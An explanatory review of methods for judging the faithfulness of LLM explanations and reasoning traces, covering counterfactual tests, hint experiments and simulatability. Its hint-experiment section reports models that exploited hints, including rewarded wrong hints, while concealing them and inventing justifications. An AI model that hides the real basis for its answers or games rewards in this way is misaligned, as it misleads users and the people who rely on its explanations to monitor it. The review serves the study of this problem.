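# How to measure the quality of explanations written by large language models, and when to show them to users

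## What kinds of explanation language models give, and what can be good about them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Companies have built chatbots, coding assistants and medical aids on such models. When people ask one of these tools a question, they usually get both an answer and an explanation of why the answer is right or how the model arrived at it. The explanation may be a few sentences long, or sometimes several pages.

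Before LLMs were common, the field of explainable AI studied how to tell good explanations from bad ones and when to show them to users. Its methods were built for narrow models, such as a program that predicts one disease, and its explanations were mostly scores or heat maps that marked the important parts of an input. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes how the problem has changed. The older systems were reliable in their own domain but opaque, so researchers looked for ways to help users trust them. An LLM gives a readable explanation for any answer, including a wrong one, so the difficulty now is judging how good that explanation is.

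### The texts a user meets

Many current models write a reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, before they answer. In the trace, the model may try an approach, check a figure, or give up and start again. It then produces the answer with the whole trace as input. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

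Few users see a raw trace from the largest companies. OpenAI withholds it and gives developers a summary if they ask for one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, states that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models hide the summary unless the developer turns it on. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Some other models, including DeepSeek R1, show the full text. A summary may misreport the trace, and the trace itself may be a poor guide to what produced the answer.

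A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and justifies it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes the difference in order as a difference in probabilities. Let x be the question, y the answer, z a post-hoc explanation and r a reasoning trace:

- post-hoc explanation: the model draws y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y);
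- reasoning trace: the model draws r from p(r | x), then y from p(y | x, r).

A reasoning trace may or may not influence the model's answer, but a post-hoc explanation can't, because it is written after the answer. When a model writes both, they may disagree. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that reasoning in a trace can steer an answer while the model's later explanation omits that influence.

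Traces and post-hoc explanations are both self-explanations when a model gives them for its own answer. Another model can also write a post-hoc explanation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered exam questions and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications. V3 argued for the answer in one version and both for and against it in another.

LLMs also explain predictions made by other kinds of model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. A conventional model trained on tabular data makes a prediction. A method called SHAP then splits the prediction into contributions from each input feature and ranks them by size. An LLM is prompted with the ranked list and turns it into a short story of causes and effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises a study by Martens and colleagues in which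 general users found such stories more convincing than the bare SHAP output in 93% of cases. The users' measured understanding of the model also tended to improve considerably, but how often they agreed with its decisions did not change.

This pipeline can go wrong before the LLM writes anything. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Some patients lack a brain scan or a spinal fluid test, and the model then uses a substitute value. Kamalov simulated this by hiding some test results from the model for 307 patients with complete records. The hidden tests still received between 12% and 23% of the total attribution, depending on how the system filled in the missing values. The more attribution they received,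 the more often the LLM's report cited them as evidence, and an LLM that followed the attribution perfectly would have made the same mistake.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, correctness and usefulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often conflated the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, worse than one that nobody would believe.

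*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives a narrower definition of faithfulness for reasoning traces, in which a trace is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. It treats the validity of the steps separately. Validity is close to correctness, which is whether the statements in an explanation are true and whether they support the answer. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what the reader can do, such as decide well or predict what the model will do next.

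"Plausibility" has no settled definition. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) defines it as logical coherence and consistency with domain knowledge, which is closer to correctness than to persuasiveness. Two papers that report "plausibility" scores may therefore have measured different things.

An explanation can have some of the four properties without the others, as a medical example shows. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave LLMs short patient profiles and asked whether each patient had heart disease. A typical profile lists sex, age band, type of chest pain, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few results from an electrocardiogram. Suppose a model answers "heart disease" for one such patient and gives cholesterol as the reason. The four variations below are hypothetical.

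An explanation can be faithful to what drove a model's answer and still be medically false. For example, a model predicts heart disease for a patient whose profile lists low cholesterol, and explains that low cholesterol clogs the arteries. When a researcher changes the entry to "normal", the answer switches to "no heart disease", which suggests that the model did rely on this mistaken belief. A faithful explanation can be most valuable when its content is wrong, because it shows a cardiologist why to ignore the answer.

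An explanation can be **true but unfaithful**. For example, a model might explain its answer about a patient with high cholesterol by saying that high cholesterol raises the risk of coronary disease. That is true, but the answer stays the same when a researcher lowers the patient's cholesterol, and changes when the researcher makes the patient ten years younger. Mayne and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with two patients who differ only in age and get different answers, and conclude that a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. *LExT* (2025) found a similar gap when it scored several models on medical questions. Phi, a small model, came close to the others on correctness but did worse on faithfulness.

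**An explanation can be convincing but neither true nor faithful.** The profile lists normal cholesterol, but the explanation describes in confident clinical prose how years of raised cholesterol have narrowed the patient's arteries. The model in fact based its answer on age. A hurried reader may well accept the explanation. Kamalov found comparable failures in reports on real patient records. Without special instructions, freely downloadable LLMs mentioned that a test was missing in only 48% of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised the figure to 88%. The reports also included claims about whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction. These may be the most important claims for a doctor deciding what to order next, but they were right only 27% to 41% of the time until Kamalov added a step that checked them against the prediction model.

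**An explanation can be faithful but too long to use.** The model did rely on cholesterol, but its trace records this in the middle of fifteen thousand words, after two false starts and before a long digression on blood sugar. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described real traces as overly long, repetitive and hard to follow where the model corrected itself. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw traces with two diagrams of the same reasoning. Readers of the raw text wrote poorer summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.0 on a three-point scale, against 1.5 for either diagram. The groups were small, but the result is consistent with the interview participants' complaints. Shortening the trace would help the reader, but the shorter version would be a new text that could itself be unfaithful.

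An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon lean towards the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. They conclude that a reader's improved performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Their argument concerns the reader's own task, such as diagnosing a patient. It does not cover the task of predicting the model's answers about other patients, which Mayne and colleagues use to measure faithfulness.

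### Why nobody can look up the real reasons

Researchers cannot grade faithfulness by comparing an explanation with a list of the model's real reasons, because no such list exists. A researcher with full access can record everything the model computes, but the record will contain only a very long series of arithmetic operations, not stated reasons such as a sentence about cholesterol. Some methods link parts of the computation to recognisable concepts, but Sun points out that a match with selected internal signals may capture only part of what the model computed.

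Human graders cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. Graders can report only whether an explanation convinces them, which is plausibility. Comparison with the medically correct answer does not help either, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be entirely faithful. Asking the model for its reasons only produces another explanation to grade.

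A person's fluent and sincere account of a decision likewise doesn't prove where the decision came from. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites findings from psychology that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that they give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome.

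Researchers therefore test consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have, and each test leans on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three at work in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method that gives different accounts of two models with identical behaviour then fails.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two near-identical patients with the same diagnosis should then get near-identical explanations.
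- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A researcher can then delete the part that the explanation calls decisive and see whether the answer changes.

Each of these assumptions can fail. In a sample where older patients also have higher cholesterol, a model that uses age and a model that uses cholesterol may agree on every patient, and differ only when someone tests a young patient with high cholesterol. The third assumption fails whenever two features matter only in combination, and Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly say they do not endorse it.

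They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so loses information, which means a critic can always find some input on which the two diverge. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Progress on such measures has been slow. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

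### Evaluation with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. The most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. For example, cardiologists would diagnose patients with the help of the model's explanations, and the researcher would count how many errors they caught. The paper adds a baseline, which is how well the same doctors do with explanations written by other people.

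Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them simpler tasks, so they don't need medical training. They might pick the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. They might instead read a profile with an explanation and predict the model's answer, or work out what would have to change in the profile for the model to answer differently. These two tasks show whether participants have learned anything about the model.

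Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and involves no human participants. It costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something people need. Most faithfulness tests also belong at this level, but they exclude people because human opinion must not affect the result.

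LLMs have made the scheme's categories harder to separate. Mayne and colleagues gave the prediction exercise to five language models instead of human participants. This makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but an explanation that helps one LLM predict another may be less useful to a nurse.

### Reliance and the moment of reading

A reader, such as a doctor, relies on a language model when she follows its answer in her own decision, whether or not she says she trusts it. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. An explanation can increase either one. Researchers separate these effects with formulas that compare the reader's decisions with whether the model's answers were right.

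The effect of an explanation also depends on when the doctor reads it and whether she can check the diagnosis herself. If she reads about cholesterol before examining the patient, she may go straight to the blood test and give less thought to his age. If she has already reached a view, she can compare it with the explanation, and may recheck the record if the two disagree. If she can easily check the diagnosis herself, she may not need the explanation at all. To account for this last problem, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates who could follow explanations of hard exam questions but were unlikely to be able to solve the questions themselves.

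Whether an explanation is useful also depends on time and stakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a bedside decision calls for an explanation the reader can take in quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend days on one. They also say that some systems, such as postal code sorting, need no explanation, because their mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that they work. If software acts on its own conclusion, for instance by ordering a drug, a later explanation can help someone investigate an error but comes too late to stop the order.

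## Testing faithfulness by changing the input or the explanation

Most tests of faithfulness rely on the idea that if a factor determined the model's answer, changing that factor should change the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. For example, if a model's diagnosis depends on the patient's age, an explanation that cites only high cholesterol, which had no effect on the diagnosis, is unfaithful.

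Researchers can run these tests without access to the inside of the model, so they can test commercial models too. But the reasoning behind the tests does not always hold. A factor can matter even though changing it alone has no effect, and an explanation can name the right factor simply because it names every factor. The tests differ mainly in what they change and in how they handle such cases.

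### Inserting a word that changes the answer

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument into an automatic test. The test used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model's answer was "neither". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". The new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, which failed the test because it did not mention the colour.

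To compute a score, let I = 1 if an insertion changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let E = 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Over many insertions:

score = Σ(E × I) / Σ I

If 200 insertions change the answer and the explanations mention 80 of them, the score is 0.4.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a model to find insertions that change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. With both methods combined, they found a word that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of the test items in e-SNLI, and for up to 59% in a set of common-sense questions. They tested T5-base, which is very small by current standards, so these figures are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies it with 20 insertions per item, which a GPT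 model writes so that the sentences stay coherent.

Readers often would not suspect the word that changes a model's answer. In a later experiment, Qwen2.5-72B was almost certain that a text about a man sweeping the ground did not settle whether he was outdoors. After researchers described a building in the text as "greyish", the model was 94% sure that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

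Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers may have missed the insertion that would have revealed an unfaithful explanation. Failing is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, but it isn't conclusive. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the sentence, which may then decide the answer. They assume that this is rare, and that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

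The researchers also tested whether the reasons in an explanation were enough for the answer. If they are, a new input that contains only those reasons should get the same answer. One explanation stated that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the model saw only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered, contrary to the explanation, that the second sentence followed from the first. This test is hard to apply widely because someone must turn free prose back into an input, which the researchers managed for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

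### Explanations that mention everything

A model can get a perfect score on the inserted-word test by copying the whole question into its explanation. The explanation will then always include the inserted word, but it won't show the reader which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) raised this objection and proposed measuring instead whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

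They also replaced the yes-or-no measure of influence. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may flip the top answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. They therefore measured the total shift between the model's probabilities before the insertion (P) and after it (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y

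The Correlational Counterfactual Test score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a mention carries no information about the word's influence.

Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, did best on common-sense questions by one measure and worst by the other. Its explanations omitted only 24% of the words that changed the answer, the lowest rate on the three datasets, but the correlation was also the lowest, at 0.08. The explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned almost any word that the researchers inserted. On e-SNLI the omission rate was slightly higher, at 29%, but the correlation was 0.41.

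The same group, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), extended this work to 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They proved that explanations with no information about influence can get a perfect score on the original test but cannot score above zero on the correlation. They also found that a simple yes-or-no measure of influence, once it is part of a correlation, works nearly as well as one based on the models' answer probabilities. This is useful because many companies do not release those probabilities.

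Correlation has a bias of its own, however, in favour of short explanations. Random words rarely change an answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. The score then depends mostly on how well an explanation avoids the many unimportant words. Siegel and colleagues give a formula for this, where t is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f is the share of unimportant words that they mention, and k is the number of influential words for each unimportant one:

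correlation = √k (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)]

If explanations mention 90% of influential words and 10% of unimportant ones, the formula gives 0.80 when the two kinds of word are equally common. It gives 0.26 when there are a hundred unimportant words for every influential one, even though the explanations are no worse.

To fix this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot t against f. The area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1, and does not depend on how rare influential words are. Within each family, larger models scored higher. They caution that their questions were ordinary common-sense ones, where a model has little reason to give anything but the real grounds for its answer. If models mainly leave out reasons that people would object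 to, such tests will make them look more faithful than they are.

CC-SHAP, a measure from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), instead compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. A later section covers whether such measures agree with one another.

### Hidden hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested influences that an explanation meant to sound reasonable would probably leave out. In one set-up, worked examples in the prompt pushed the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, and its reasoning trace justified the choice without mentioning the examples.

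In 2025, Anthropic used the same design on two models that write long traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers then measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint when the model had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%.

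The traces that left out the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models were not omitting them to save space. Training on harder problems increased acknowledgement at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. Some invented an argument for the wrong answer.

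Anthropic later reported that its newer models used such hints so rarely that it had nothing to measure. This was partly wrong, because when researchers repeated the test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, all of them still followed some hints. The Claude models did follow wrong hints less often than their predecessors had. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged it, although the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning traces.

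The replication also casts doubt on the exact 2025 figures. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and it seemed to acknowledge them far more often in its traces. Part of the difference came from the LLM judge that decided whether R1 had acknowledged the hint, because an older judge gave lower scores to the same traces. Correct hints are also harder to interpret, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without using the hint, and then it has no use of the hint to acknowledge.

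### Changing one fact in a realistic case

Real explanations refer to concepts such as a patient's age or a candidate's experience, and rarely to single words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, character and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either set mentioned gender.

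In their general method, a second LLM lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. Matton and colleagues then compute three quantities:

- The causal effect of a concept, CE, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed question and its answers to the original. This is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is 0 when they are identical.
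- The implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original question and its changed versions.
- The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in the question.

As a hypothetical example, we run the model many times on each version of the heart-disease patient's profile, and it answers "heart disease" in 80% of the runs on the original.

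| Change to the profile | "Heart disease" answers after the change | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age lowered by ten years | 30% | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Different type of chest pain | 60% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cholesterol lowered to normal | 76% | 0.005 | 0.95 |

For age, CE is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.97, so the concepts the model's explanations mention most are the ones that affect its answers least. But a correlation over three concepts is very unstable, so Matton and colleagues combine information from all the questions in a dataset. They assume that similar concepts, such as different mentions of gender, have effects of similar size.

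The researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the models. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked who was incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose. The two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous, which was true. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had contributed to their caution, but their explanations omitted this.

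Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

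Changing a fact in a medical record can also make the record incoherent. Suppose a researcher changes the patient's chest pain to "none", but another line still describes pain during exercise. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the contradiction rather than the missing pain. Matton and colleagues avoided some of this by removing facts from the medical questions instead of changing them, since they could not always judge what a small change in a test result should mean. But leaving out a fact can also convey information, because a doctor who omits a test may have thought it unnecessary. Tests that insert words have a similar problem, because the edited sentences can sound unnatural. For their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues had an LLM rate how natural the edited sentences were and kept only the top 5%, because many in the top 20% still read very oddly.

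Another difficulty is that the model can infer a deleted fact from related ones. If the profile mentions that the patient is retired, the model can still guess that the patient is old after the researcher deletes the age, so age will seem to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several correlated concepts together.

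### When either of two factors is enough

Suppose the patient is 75 and has typical angina, and the model diagnoses heart disease whenever either fact is present. Lowering only the age or removing only the angina doesn't change the diagnosis, because the remaining fact is enough. A test that changes one factor at a time will therefore show no effect for either, and an explanation that truthfully names both will look unfaithful.

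Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, deal with this by measuring two properties of each factor:

- Necessity is how often the answer changes when only that factor changes.
- Sufficiency is how often the answer stays the same when the researcher keeps that factor and hides the others.

For the 75-year-old patient, age and angina each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Sufficiency can be misleading, because every factor will look sufficient if the model would diagnose heart disease from an empty profile.

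Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested explanations of two kinds of business decision. In one task, the model read an invented client profile with 18 entries, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a user's request to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each request combined an ordinary question with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. Each task had 100 cases. The model also had to rank the three most influential factors, choosing from a fixed list. The researchers then changed or isolated each factor and ran the model three times on each altered input.

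They tested three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The averages were:

| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a request |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Cases where an unnamed factor had higher necessity than the weakest named one | 58% | 26% |
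| Cases where an unnamed factor had higher sufficiency than the weakest named one | 58% | 9% |

The prompt had told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would decide it, but their lists only partly matched these criteria.

The omission rates depend partly on how many factors the model left unnamed. A risky request had at most four factors, so after the model named three, there was at most one left to omit. A client profile left 15 unnamed factors, and with only three runs per factor, one of them could easily score higher than a named factor by chance. The group averages also suggest a less serious problem than the omission rates do. In the adviser task, the three named factors had a mean necessity of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The lists included influential factors but missed others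 that were about as influential.

When rating requests, the models cited attempts to bypass the chatbot's safety rules more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. This pattern would mislead anyone who used the explanations to monitor a system. The models may have named the factor that sounded most serious.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the adviser task, the share of answers that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. But the correlation between the order of the named factors and their necessity rose from 0.19 to 0.45 at medium effort, then fell to 0.35.

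The results also depend on the size of each change. To test necessity in the adviser task, the researchers moved a client's age or income to the opposite end of the scale. Smaller changes had less effect. When they swapped a risky passage for another of the same type, the differences between the first, second and third named factors almost disappeared. A doctor who wants to know whether age mattered must therefore decide how large a change in age to consider. The study also covers only short lists of factors chosen from a fixed set of names. When models could name factors in their own words, 93% of the entries in the adviser task changed from one run to the next, compared with 24% when they used the fixed list. Most users read explanations in free prose, which are harder to test this way. Normalized Simulatability Gain, covered in the next section, avoids matching factors by scoring how much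 a whole explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior.

### Cutting short or corrupting a reasoning trace

Since a reasoning trace comes before the answer, researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
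- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

For the cuts and the mistakes, the researchers recorded how often the model still gave its original answer, and plotted this against how much of the trace came before the change. The area above the curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows as the answer depends more on the trace. For the cuts, it was 0.44 on algebra problems but 0.02 on easy school science. In one algebra problem, the model gave the right answer, 7.2%, with the original trace. When the researchers changed a figure of 24% in the trace to 20%, the model carried the mistake through to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

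Rows of dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, so the trace's benefit did not come merely from the extra computation. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. These findings come from a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences, and they may not carry over to current traces, which can be thousands of times longer.

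Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. This need not contradict the finding by Siegel and colleagues that larger models are more faithful, because the two teams measured different things. A strong model can answer an easy science question without a trace, so removing the trace has no effect. Siegel and colleagues tested whether explanations mention the words that influenced the answer, which a model may do well even when the explanation played no part in producing the answer.

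For the same reason, a trace that the answer did not depend on may still be accurate. Suppose the model settles on heart disease because of the patient's age as soon as it reads the profile, and then writes a trace that gives age as the reason. Cutting the trace will not change the answer, but the trace is still accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a trace the answer does depend on may still be unfaithful. They treat their tests as ways to rule out particular failures.

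*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies this test to the hint experiments. It takes traces that don't mention a hint the model followed and replaces them with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the trace. The paper therefore argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness means that the answer depended on the trace. That definition doesn't help a reader who needs to know about the hint, though, because the hint may have shaped the trace, which then led to the answer.

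### Contradicting the explanation

Researchers can't cut a post-hoc explanation out of the process that led to the answer, because it came afterwards. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, give the model a statement that contradicts the explanation and ask the question again. If the explanation was faithful, they argue, the answer should change. The score is the difference between the model's output for the question X and its output when the prompt also contains ¬E, the opposite of the explanation E:

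S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives an example in which a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets attract each other. The model answers no and explains that similar poles repel. The researchers then add to the prompt that similar poles attract, and the model answers yes. They conclude that the original explanation was faithful. Unlike the tests that change the input, this one can check reasons that don't appear in the question, such as a law of physics.

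The method is also meant to improve explanations. An LLM writes an explanation, receives its score, and writes another, for up to 20 rounds or until the contradiction changes the answer. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 wrote explanations for the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. The scores rose well above those of ordinary self-explanations on all three datasets. According to the 2026 paper, a theoretical analysis shows that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness.

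One reason to doubt that a high score means a faithful explanation is that models tend to accept statements in a prompt. If a researcher adds that high cholesterol protects the arteries, the model may withdraw its diagnosis of heart disease even though it had originally relied on the patient's age. The change shows that the new statement can influence the answer, but not that the reason stated in the explanation influenced the original diagnosis. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test with a similar limit. The model answers the question from the explanation alone, then answers again after someone has edited the explanation to support a different option. This measures how well the model follows the text it is given.

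The second is that an explanation can score well by repeating the answer. If the explanation is only "The patient has heart disease", its opposite is "The patient does not have heart disease", and a model that reads this in the prompt will probably change its answer. Repeatedly rewriting explanations to raise their score could push them toward repeating the answer. In the 2024 paper, the rewritten explanations were also closer to ones that people had written for the same questions, which is some reassurance. But a person's reason for an answer may not be the model's, as Siegel and colleagues pointed out about the same kind of data.

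## Testing whether an explanation lets others predict the model

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. The argument that links it to faithfulness has three premises:

- A faithful explanation states the criteria behind the model's answer.
- The model applies the same criteria to similar inputs.
- An observer who knows the criteria can work out what they imply for a similar input.

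If all three hold, a faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 62-year-old and explains that the patient's age decided the diagnosis. An observer who reads this should expect a different answer for a 45-year-old with the same test results. If the model gives the same answer, that is evidence against the explanation.

The second premise fails if the model answers partly at random, and the third fails if the criteria are too complicated to apply. In an extreme case described in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a printout of all the numbers inside a model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict an answer from it. Nor does an explanation that improves predictions have to be faithful, because it can improve them for reasons unrelated to how the model decided.

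### Explanations that give away the answer

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer by comparing predictions made with and without it. Their observer, the small model T5, predicted the same answer that the explanation was about. This was too easy when the explanation stated the answer, a problem they call label leakage. For example, one question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without learning anything about how the model chose.

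Hase and colleagues counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could name the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They did not treat leaking as a fault in itself, since explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on the e-SNLI sentence pairs. Instead, they calculated the gain separately for the two groups and took the average:

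LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

The gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. On the common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and those written by people. The observer predicted 92% of answers with the model's explanations and 90% with the human ones, but the adjusted scores were −1.3 points for the model and 14.7 for the people. A drawback of equal weighting is that when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score.

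Crowd workers also rated the explanations. Their ratings were higher for explanations that leaked the answer, but had little relation to the adjusted score.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem of leakage by testing readers' predictions on new questions. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

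In this method, an LLM writes up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People use the explanation to predict the model's answer to each question, and set aside any question for which the explanation doesn't imply an answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the predicted answer. A second score, generality, measures how varied those questions are, because a reader can predict more answers from an explanation that covers all birds than from one that covers only eagles.

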